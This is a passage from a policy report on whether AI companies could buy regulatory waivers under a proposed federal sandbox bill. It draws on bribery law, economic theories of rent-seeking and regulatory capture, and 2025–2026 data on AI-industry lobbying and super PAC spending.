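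Political donations have even stronger protection. Candidates routinely ask for money from people who want something from government, so courts are reluctant to infer a crime from a donation followed by a favour. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that accepting a campaign contribution was extortion only if the official had made an explicit promise in return. Many lower courts have since applied a similar test to bribery.

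Congress also has limited room to ban such donations. Since the 1970s the U.S. Supreme Court has allowed Congress to restrict political money to prevent corruption, but the Court's idea of corruption has narrowed. Campaign Legal Center's *The Court's Changing Conception of Corruption* recounts that in *McConnell v. FEC*, in 2003, the Court accepted that a wealthy donor could get preferential treatment by buying influence and access without buying votes outright. In *McCutcheon v. FEC*, in 2014, the Court quoted an earlier ruling that "ingratiation and access . . . are not corruption" and held that only an exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of one, could justify a limit.

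Cruz himself helped entrench that view. In *Federal Election Comm'n v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022), his campaign persuaded the U.S. Supreme Court to strike down a limit on using post-election donations to repay a candidate's loans to the campaign. The government had cited reports that such donors might gain greater influence or access, but the Court said this was not the kind of corruption the government may target.

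The most recent ruling followed the same reasoning. On 30 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates (FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026)). The majority said that contribution limits, disclosure and the rules on donations earmarked for a candidate were enough to prevent corruption. In a dissent quoted by Ballotpedia, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a donor could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to pay a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 given directly to the candidate.

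An older rule, which might apply to some AI companies, bars federal contractors from contributing to candidates, parties or super PACs while they are negotiating or carrying out a contract. But their executives can still give their own money, and the rule does not cover a company that only wants a waiver.

Any case that involved the president would face further obstacles. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents at least presumptive immunity for official acts. It said prosecutors in a bribery case could present evidence of what a president had demanded or accepted, but could not use the president's private records or his advisers' testimony to probe the official act itself. That immunity would not protect the Director or the company, although a president could pardon them. The Justice Department, whose leaders the president can dismiss, would decide whether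 to bring charges. A later administration could prosecute within the usual five-year limit.

### The five premises

The claim that companies could buy waivers depends on five premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials have wide discretion, and the final decision sits close to the president | Vague criteria and a White House override | Fixed criteria, or refusals by agencies that stand |
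| A waiver is valuable to a single company | Companies apply alone and gain on rivals that must still comply | Few companies apply, or rivals quickly get the same relief |
| Companies can give officials something they want | Large donations, gifts or job offers from companies with applications pending | Small sums, or limits that companies cannot get around |
| Officials respond to those benefits | Donors win more often than similar companies that gave nothing | Donors and non-donors with similar applications do equally well |
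| Existing checks would not stop it | Waivers survive even after evidence of favouritism emerges | Courts, Congress or investigators uncover and reverse such waivers |

The bill would let the Director overrule any agency under a loosely worded standard, which largely supports the critics' premise about discretion. An honest Director might use that power sparingly, but nothing in the bill would require it.

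Establishing whether officials respond to benefits is much harder. Companies that donate tend to be larger, with better lawyers and perhaps better products, so they might win more waivers without any favouritism. They may also give to politicians who already agreed with them. A fair test would compare donors with similar applicants that did not donate. A change of government offers another test, because a company that owed its success to political ties should do worse once the other party takes over.

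A lack of prosecutions would be little evidence against the worry, because much of the feared conduct is legal. A finding that donations had no effect would weaken the claim about donors but not the claim about access, which requires only that officials rely heavily on the companies they hear from most.

### How supporters reply

Supporters have mostly answered the charge that waivers are dangerous, but several of their arguments also bear on whether companies could buy them.

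Some rules are badly out of date. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that the government had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations. This figure shows neglect more than harm, since an old rule can still be a good one. The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* gives the example of a device that uses AI to read heart images. The device could improve as it receives data from more patients, but its maker may need FDA approval even for minor changes. Since 2022 Congress has let manufacturers get approval for planned changes in advance, which eases the problem without a waiver. Kraus, who is not an advocate for the bill, accepts that when rules slow innovation, "real people bear real costs".

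If some rules should be repealed, a company may deserve its waiver, and a donor that receives one has not necessarily bought it. The Reason Foundation also argues that temporary relief for one product is politically easier than a new rule for a whole industry. Goodwin largely agrees that waivers are easier, which is part of what worries him. He thinks an administration could use them to effectively repeal rules almost immediately for the companies it selects.

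Cruz's best-known reply is that a sandbox is "not a free pass". In remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he said that people who create or use AI would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". This is right about statutes and is a fair answer to critics who spoke of exemption from the law, but it is wrong about the waived rule, since a waiver excuses one company from something that binds others. Turner Loesel (2025), in *Putting Our AI Regulations to the Test*, adds that companies would lose their protection if they failed to report harmful incidents. That condition would limit what a company could do with a waiver, but an official could still choose the company for the wrong reasons.

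Kratsios cited a precedent from the drone industry at the September hearing. He said that a pilot programme Trump ordered in his first term had let companies test drones in real conditions, and that the results had helped the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) write a draft rule, FedScoop reported. The example supports the claim that trials can lead to better rules for everyone, though the draft came almost eight years after Trump's order. But the FAA and its parent department ran that programme themselves, and no White House official had the power to grant a drone waiver that the FAA had refused, so the programme provides little evidence about the override.

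Some advocates of sandboxes have accepted not having an override. The Libertas Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes sandboxes, has described an earlier federal proposal under which an agency's objection would have blocked a waiver outright.

The most direct reply to the critics is that waivers would help companies too small to buy influence. Loesel argues that start-ups have the most to gain because large technology firms already have the lawyers and money to cope with complicated rules. Rees Empey (2025), also of the Libertas Institute, made a similar case to a Kansas Senate committee about state sandboxes. He said that a start-up with an unusual product can ask for a trial instead of paying lobbyists and lawyers to get the law changed, and that sandbox staff sometimes tell a company its product is already legal.

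Both sides therefore claim to speak for small companies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *WTAS*, short for "what they are saying", includes endorsements from a start-up group, the American Innovators Network, and from Meta, which praised the "broad scope" of Cruz's proposal. It also includes a more guarded welcome from Microsoft. This support suggests that large companies think the bill would benefit them, but it does not show that they expect special treatment.

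Empey's argument is strongest when applying is cheap and an official does much of the work on the application. Cruz's bill would let the Director help with applications, but a company would still have to make its own case on benefits and risks, and might have to argue an appeal against a federal agency's lawyers and scientists. Large companies already employ people who can do that.

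## Why would a firm seek a private exemption, and why would an official grant it?

Since the 1960s economists have tried to explain why firms pay for political favours and what officials gain by granting them. Most of their work is about tariffs, licences and price controls, but much of it also applies to waivers.

### Why small groups organise more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Repealing a rule benefits a whole industry, so each firm has a reason to let the others pay for the lobbying. Economists call this free riding. It is worse in larger groups because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and shirking is harder to spot. Large groups usually need to offer members something extra for joining, such as insurance or a journal.

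Olson's argument helps explain why producers often defeat consumers. Suppose a change in the rules costs ten million borrowers $1 each and gives ten lenders $1 million each. The total loss equals the total gain, but each borrower has little reason to fight over $1, while each lender has good reason to hire a lobbyist. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication on economics and politics, George Stigler drew on Olson in concluding that the more compact producer group would win such contests.

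A waiver avoids free riding altogether, because only the firm that applied for it gets the benefit.

### An invented example: ten firms and one rule

Suppose that complying with a federal rule costs each of ten AI companies $10 million, and that the lobbying needed to repeal it would cost $40 million. Repeal would save the group $100 million, but no single company would spend $40 million to save $10 million. If they split the bill, each would pay $4 million and come out $6 million ahead. A company that left the other nine to pay would come out $10 million ahead, so each waits for the others and the rule may survive.

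Now suppose a private waiver costs $3 million in lawyers, lobbyists and technical reports. A company that gets one saves $10 million and comes out $7 million ahead, whatever the others do, so all ten apply. Together they spend $30 million, less than repeal would have cost, and the rule still binds everyone else. A start-up that would save only $1 million has no reason to spend $3 million on a waiver.

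Free riding is less of an obstacle when one company is much bigger than the rest. If repeal were worth $50 million to the largest of the ten, that company would pay the whole $40 million itself. This fits a pattern that the economist Bombardini starts from in studying lobbying by individual firms. Industries whose firms differ more from one another tend to get more protection from imports. AI has a few very large developers, so Olson's argument is no reason to expect them to neglect repeal or preemption. Waivers would give them another option, which they could pursue without cooperating.

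Rivals' waivers can also force a company to seek its own. Change the example so that the rule costs each company only $2 million, but a company free of it could take $8 million of business from rivals that still had to comply. A waiver is again worth $10 million to a company that holds the only one. A company that was alone in lacking one would lose $8 million of business. After the $3 million cost of applying, the company's position would be:

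| | No rival has a waiver | All nine rivals have waivers |
|---|---|---|
| Company gets a waiver | $7 million better off | $1 million worse off |
| Company does not apply | No change | $8 million worse off |

The company does better by applying in both cases, so all ten apply. Once all are exempt, none can use its exemption to take business from the others. Each company has spent $3 million to save $2 million, so all would have been better off if the government had offered no waivers. A company in this position may only want officials to treat it the same as its competitors.

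Under Cruz's bill, any company could sign up to waivers that the OSTP Director proposed, which would ease that pressure. But a company that won its own waiver would keep its advantage until rivals had been through the same process, which could take six months or more. During that time, it would have little reason to help pay for lobbying to repeal the rule, and might even prefer to keep it, since it would now burden only its competitors.

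### The cost of competing for favours

Economists call this kind of spending rent-seeking. Firms spend resources to gain from government favour instead of from production. Gordon Tullock described the problem in 1967, in an article reprinted as *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (2008). Earlier studies had found that tariffs and monopolies did very little economic damage. Tullock argued that these studies had left out what people spend to obtain such privileges or defend themselves against them. He compared this to theft, which only transfers property but leads thieves to buy tools and householders to buy locks.

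Anne Krueger, who coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974, studied countries where businesses needed a government licence to import goods. She estimated that regulation in India in 1964 had created privileges worth 7.3 percent of national income, according to Econlib, an online economics library. A passage quoted in Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* describes how firms competed for licences. Some travelled to the capital or moved there. Others paid bribes, hired officials' relatives or gave officials jobs when they retired. Travel uses up resources, while bribes and jobs pass part of the gain to the officials.

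Firms may also change their behavior to qualify. Krueger noted that Turkish exporters had shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company might add a trivial AI feature to a product just to become eligible.

Firms waste more on lobbying when officials limit the number of waivers. In Tullock's 1980 model, each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If ten identical firms compete for one waiver worth $10 million, each does best by spending $900,000, so together they spend $9 million. Cruz's bill sets no limit on the number of waivers, which would avoid such a contest, but a Director who granted very few could still create one.

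### What officials gain

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which must give political parties "votes and resources" in return. These resources include campaign contributions, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. He also suspected that legislative leaders received much of their reward outside politics. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because every business needs a lawyer and can hire a politician's firm without paying a bribe.

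Stigler argued that voters do little to stop officials from granting favors to industries, because learning about each policy would take more effort than it was worth to them. A representative who refuses subsidies to ten large industries faces determined opposition from all ten and gains little support from voters. Competition between parties does limit what the party in power can demand in return for favors, since an industry can support the opposition if it demands too much. Stigler expected a party that was secure in office to demand more.

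His theory also explains why firms often prefer favourable rules to cash. New firms would enter the industry to share a subsidy, but a rule that keeps newcomers out protects the gains of those already there. A waiver can do the same if established companies can get one more easily than new ones.

Stigler's evidence was mixed. He found that states in the early 1930s tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had longer average hauls. Trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. A largely admiring ProMarket essay on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists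 "Stigler overclaims" first among the article's weaknesses.

One of Stigler's examples even supports the case for waivers. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest got only 3.8 percent. He thought that small firms generally had more influence in politics than in the market. But the refiners got their quotas under a common schedule, and none had to argue its own case.

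Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into equations and found a limit to what industry could get. In his model, the official wants the largest possible political majority, M:

M = nf − (N − n)h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number who benefit from a decision, f is the probability that a beneficiary supports the official, and h is the probability that someone who bears the cost opposes the official. Support rises with the benefit to each member of the favoured group, minus the group's spending on organising and campaigning. Opposition rises with the cost to each loser, but the favoured group can reduce that opposition by paying for persuasion.

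As the official gives the group more, each extra dollar wins less support and provokes more opposition. The official stops when the added support and the added opposition are equal, which always leaves the group with less than it would choose for itself. Peltzman concluded that officials would not serve only one economic interest, and that they might favour some consumers and burden some producers.

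The OSTP Director is unelected but serves a president whose party faces elections. Peltzman's reasoning suggests that the Director would grant waivers most freely where the people at risk were unlikely to notice, and would become stricter after a well-publicised accident. The Director might also try to placate the company's opponents by attaching conditions that the company disliked.

Officials can also have good reasons to grant a waiver. Some rules are out of date, as the bill's supporters say, and agencies may be too cautious, because the public blames them for injuries from products they allowed but seldom for the lost benefits of products they blocked. An override could correct that bias. A high approval rate would therefore be consistent with either favouritism or agencies having refused too many requests.

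### When the official makes the threat

In Stigler's account, firms approach politicians to ask for favours. Fred McChesney, a legal scholar and economist, pointed out that politicians can also approach firms and demand payment for leaving them alone, which he called rent extraction. *High Plains Drifters* (McChesney 1998) compares this to a protection racket. A company will pay as much to avoid a $1 million tax as to receive a $1 million favour, but only the favour can leave it richer than before.

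California politicians called bills introduced to extract contributions "milker bills", and in Illinois they were called "fetcher bills". The threat to pass such a bill must be credible, so politicians sometimes have to carry it out against those who do not pay. They also have to leave firms enough profit to be worth threatening again.

In McChesney's most relevant example, Congress ordered the FTC in 1975 to begin writing a rule on used-car warranties, and the FTC eventually required dealers to disclose defects. Dealers then spent millions asking Congress for relief, according to an article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank. Congress vetoed the rule in 1982. *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (McChesney, 1988) cites a study of the dealers' donations. Of the 251 legislators who supported the veto and ran again that year, 89 percent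 received money from the dealers' association, averaging more than $2,300. Of the 125 who opposed it, 22 percent received money, averaging about $1,000.

These figures don't show who started the exchange. The dealers may have paid to remove a useless burden that Congress had created, or to escape a rule that protected buyers from defective cars. They may also have been supporting politicians who already agreed with them, though 66 of the politicians who backed the veto had received nothing from the association in the previous election.

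An official who can grant private exemptions has another reason to keep a burdensome rule, since repealing it would end the applications. McChesney repeats a press account of an extreme case in Brazil, where President Fernando Collor's government froze larger bank deposits for 18 months. Companies could allegedly get their money released by paying a 10 percent commission. Brazil's Supreme Court acquitted Collor of corruption in 1994.

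Cruz's bill offers some protection against this danger. The Director could refuse a renewal only on narrow grounds, which would make it harder to demand a new favour from a company each time its exemption came up for renewal, every two years. The yearly list of rules to repeal would also give the Director a way to remove a bad rule for everyone. But the Director could decide what to put on the list, and a company awaiting a first ruling would have less protection than one seeking a renewal.

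McChesney argues that where government already has the power to impose harmful costs, letting firms pay to avoid them can leave society better off than enforcing the costs on everyone. This holds for a rule that does more harm than good, but a firm that paid for an exemption from a safety rule that works would be buying permission to put other people at risk.

### How much would a favour cost?

The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman built the best-known model of how a government weighs money against the public interest. They presented it in *Protection For Sale* (1992) and described it in plainer terms in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (2000). Each organised industry offers the government a schedule of contributions, stating how much it would give in return for each possible set of tariffs. The government compares the offers and chooses the tariffs that give the highest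 value of

G = C + aW

This version of the formula comes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Trade Policy Theory (II)* (2013). C is the total of all contributions, and W is the welfare of the whole population, including the owners of the lobbying industries. The weight a is the value the government puts on a dollar of public welfare, measured in dollars of contributions. If a is zero, the government cares only about contributions. If a is very large, almost no contribution could persuade it to adopt a harmful policy.

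Solving the model gives a formula for each industry's tariff rate, t:

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

I equals 1 if the industry has an organised lobby and 0 otherwise, and α is the share of the population that some lobby represents. z is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises.

Organised industries therefore get protection and unorganised ones lose out. Among organised industries, protection rises with z, because producers with more sales gain more from higher prices. It falls as e rises, because tariffs then do more damage to the economy. Tariffs disappear if the government cares only about welfare. They also disappear if lobbies represent everyone, because their members then bear the full cost of one another's tariffs.

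Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on American manufacturing. They used 1983 data on non-tariff barriers, such as anti-dumping duties, because governments negotiate tariffs with one another. The pattern across 107 industries broadly fitted the model, although the evidence for the predicted link between output and protection among organised industries was weak. Adding other factors, such as unionisation and market concentration, did not significantly improve the fit.

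Goldberg and Maggi estimated that the government gave public welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions a weight of about 0.02, on a scale where the two add up to 1. The government therefore acted as if a dollar of public welfare was worth about $49 in contributions. They could still reject the hypothesis that it cared about welfare alone.

If the OSTP Director used the same weights, few harmful waivers would be for sale. Suppose a waiver is worth $10 million to a company and does $15 million of harm to everyone else, a net loss of $5 million. The Director would require at least $245 million in contributions, and the company would pay no more than $10 million, so the waiver would not be sold. But if the harm were $10.1 million, the net loss would be only $100,000, and a contribution of $4.9 million would be enough. The company would keep just over half its gain, and the public would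 bear all the harm. Even an official who cared a great deal about total welfare might therefore sell a waiver that mostly moved money from the public to a company.

The estimate is strong evidence against the most cynical view of government, but it comes from trade policy in a single year. American trade barriers were low in 1983, and in the model, barriers are low only if officials care about welfare. Officials might have kept them low for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation by other countries.

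Officials may also give less weight to public welfare when they decide on waivers. In later work, Grossman and Helpman found that parties pay more attention to welfare when more voters understand the issues, and few voters would follow a dispute over one company's exemption. In the same model, lobbies rarely give more than the minimum they need to exert influence, so a company that made only a small donation could still have bought influence.

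### Influence without payment

In these models, officials know how much harm a policy will do, but a Director ruling on a waiver would have to estimate it, often from the company's own data. Suppose the true expected harm in the example was $15 million, but the company's engineers, in good faith, persuaded the Director that it was $9 million. The Director would then approve the waiver without receiving anything in return, believing that it served the public.

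The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls one form of this problem "information capture". In a 2010 article she argued that companies can control a rulemaking by supplying more technical material than others can absorb. Agencies must consider what they receive, and courts may overturn a rule if an agency ignored an important objection, so companies have little reason to be brief. Groups with fewer experts fall behind or drop out. Even if every document is accurate, officials end up relying on the industry to explain its own evidence.

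Under Cruz's bill an agency would have only a few months to assess a company's account of its own product and justify any refusal. Much of the evidence about a new AI system might exist only inside the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites research finding that agencies turn to industry experts for guidance on emerging technologies partly because they lack the expertise and resources to regulate alone. Grossman and Helpman argue that lobbyists in general can have useful knowledge, but that officials have to discount what they say because they have a stake in the outcome.

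James Kwak, another legal scholar, described a subtler process in his 2014 chapter "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis". He suggested that financial regulators had accepted the banks' view of the world before 2008 because people more readily believe those they see as members of their own group, those they see as having high status, and those they know socially. A regulator who shares a banker's education and friends may come to share the banker's assumptions without expecting any reward.

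Kwak's account could apply to OSTP officials who used to work in technology or admire the people building AI. It could equally apply to officials who came from consumer groups and share their assumptions. People can easily allege such influence, but it leaves little evidence with which to test the claim.

### How to prove capture

Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), whose editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. To them, capture means that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

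They ask anyone alleging capture to do three things. First, the critic should say what the public interest requires, in a form others can challenge. Second, the critic should show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Third, the critic should give evidence that the industry deliberately pursued the change and that its efforts could plausibly have caused it.

If a lender won a waiver from Regulation B after giving money to a super PAC, the donation and the waiver would not be enough to prove capture. A critic would need to show that borrowers lost more from vague explanations than they gained from cheaper or more widely available credit. The critic would also need some evidence that the lender's efforts changed the decision, such as an unexplained reversal of staff advice after a meeting with its lobbyists. Because capture is a repeated pattern, one suspicious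 waiver would not show that companies had captured the whole programme.

The standard is demanding, and it can miss real favouritism when the evidence is secret. It also depends on a view of the public interest that people may dispute, especially when the danger is an AI catastrophe that nobody has experienced. But without it, critics could treat any decision that pleased a company as proof of capture.

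Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. A few undeserved waivers from a useful rule would probably be weak capture. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken the rules that bind them. This is closer to what critics fear about AI waivers than Stigler's theory, in which firms mostly want more regulation.

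### When large companies favour safety rules

Stigler's version of the argument leads to the opposite worry about AI, that the largest developers will support strict safety rules, and could buy them as a favour, to hold back smaller competitors. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established firms, and that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

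The argument is strongest when most of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose every AI developer must employ a safety team costing $5 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. The large company may gain more from weaker competition than it spends on the team.

Differences in technology can have the same effect. McChesney cites Howard Marvel's 1977 article on the English factory laws. Marvel argued that limits on working hours in the 1830s helped owners of steam-powered mills, because water-powered mills needed longer hours to make up for time lost when rivers ran low. An AI company might likewise support a rule requiring tests that it already runs and its rivals do not.

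Lawmakers can reduce the advantage by exempting small firms, but the exemption has to stay suited to newer models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more models as the technology advances, and may eventually reach smaller firms that cannot afford to comply. The revenue threshold in the three state laws partly avoids this problem because it spares smaller companies the heaviest duties, however powerful their models are.

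Whether a large company supports a rule, fights it or seeks a waiver depends on who else must comply and what kind of relief is available.

| Circumstances | What a large company would probably prefer |
|---|---|
| Costs are mostly fixed, and small rivals must comply | Keep the rule |
| The rule exempts small rivals, or costs rise steeply with size | Repeal or weaken the rule |
| Officials grant waivers one by one, and rivals struggle to get them | Keep the rule and obtain a waiver |
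| States impose different rules, and one federal rule would cost less | Preemption |

A company could thus serve its commercial interests both by supporting a safety rule in Congress and by later applying for a waiver from it. It might also support the rule because it believes its technology is dangerous, or because it fears that a competitor's accident would turn the public against the whole industry. Its support would be more convincing if the rule cost the company more than it cost its rivals and the company complied without seeking an exemption.

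## How much do AI firms spend on influence, and what do they ask for?

AI companies and the people who run them have put much more money into elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money went to congressional races, but members of Congress would not decide on individual waivers under Cruz's bill. Gifts to the president's causes are more relevant to the critics' claim, because the OSTP Director works for the president.

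### What each company spends on lobbying

Meta reported spending $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It had reported $5.8 million a year earlier.

Companies that mainly develop AI spend less, but their budgets have grown faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026.

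The table shows spending in the second quarter of 2026, the latest quarter for which this report has all six companies' own totals. Nvidia's figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026). The issues listed are examples from 2025 and 2026.

| Company | April–June 2026 | Some of the issues it has lobbied on |
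|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's safety online, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $3.57 million | Online advertising, AI, piracy |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | AI, privacy, trade, digital taxes |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | Trade in semiconductors |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

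Spending by the last three rose again in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, puts their combined total at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter and 61 percent from a year earlier.

POGO's total doesn't match the table, however. A 23 percent rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the three companies' own figures add up to $4.42 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a public database, warns against adding these fees because a company's own figure is supposed to include them. The growth rate is probably more reliable than the total.

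A diversified company's lobbying total also covers far more than AI. Axios (2025) reported that in the second quarter of 2025, Meta lobbied on misinformation and radio spectrum as well as AI, and Amazon lobbied on satellites, music licensing and telehealth. Companies report one sum for the quarter, not divided by issue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Meta's $5.9 million went toward lobbying on AI. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI reflect AI lobbying more closely, though they also cover subjects such as government contracts and copyright.

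Some of the increase in spending may be defensive. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026, the company's models went offline and a scramble to negotiate followed. OpenAI faced government delays to its latest model. A company in that position may hire lobbyists so it can resume normal business. Its higher spending would then reflect officials' power over it, much as in McChesney's account of rent extraction.

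These are small sums by Washington's standards. LegiList counts $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025. Meta's four quarterly reports for that year add up to about $26 million, or 0.5% of the total. Anthropic spent about a tenth as much as Meta.

### Counts of the whole industry

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. Unlike the companies' own totals, this figure leaves out the salaries of in-house lobbyists and includes fees from every kind of client, among them copyright owners who want tighter limits on AI developers.

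*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports a later Bloomberg Government count, which put AI lobbying revenue above $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from the same quarter of 2025. More than 100 clients had hired lobbyists for the first time. That growth rate implies revenue of about $39 million in early 2025, more than the $37.2 million reported as a record in the earlier count. The two counts must therefore use different definitions of AI lobbying, so the jump from $37.2 million to $53 million is not a real measure of growth.

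Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for six companies, a figure that has been widely repeated: Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Issue One later found that the number had reached 324 by the second quarter. The count includes both employees and lobbyists from outside firms, 30 of whom worked for firms serving at least two of the six companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta accounted for 174 of the 307, so the figure mostly reflects two companies with many interests besides AI.

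Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* gives a much larger count of more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, who reported working on AI at least once in 2025. Someone who raised AI once for a hospital or a film studio counts the same as a full-time lobbyist for OpenAI. The figure is good evidence that AI has become a common subject of lobbying, but weak evidence of how much of that lobbying favours AI companies.

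### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI industry's spending on federal races went through two networks of super PACs with opposite aims. Meta set up separate committees, which focused on state elections.

| Group | Main known backers | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Said in February 2026 that it had $125 million |
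| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to AI | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million |

Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The $125 million figure comes from Sludge (2026). Anthropic gave its $40 million in two donations, the second in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, New York Post). Meta's refund came in October, weeks before the election (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

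AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee who opposed such laws. It may have mainly wanted to deter other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the industry's super PACs as trying to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules.

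The two networks were more cautious in the autumn. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

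Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, the most the network spent on any close race, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) found that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

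*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a Democratic landslide, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Republicans would have lost many close races with or without AI money, so those defeats are weak evidence that the money had no effect, and victories in safe seats are equally weak evidence that it worked.

Some accounts combine AI with cryptocurrency, whose companies spent about twice as much as AI companies. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Crypto accounts for much of that record. Its super PACs spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

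Candidates also found that attacking the industry could help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which advertisements called for holding technology companies to account. It had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group wants Democrats to keep running on the issue, so it has an interest in a high count. But in October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

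Donations might still buy waivers despite the donors' poor record in elections. Politicians who won safe seats may be grateful for donations even if they didn't need them, as may a president whose party lost Congress. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, and officials considering a company's request could take into account what its backers might spend in the next one.

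### Gifts to the president's causes

The Brockmans gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This is the largest documented gift from an AI executive to Trump's political operation, and more than ten times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. However, the couple gave their own money, and an executive may have political or personal reasons for giving that are unrelated to the company.

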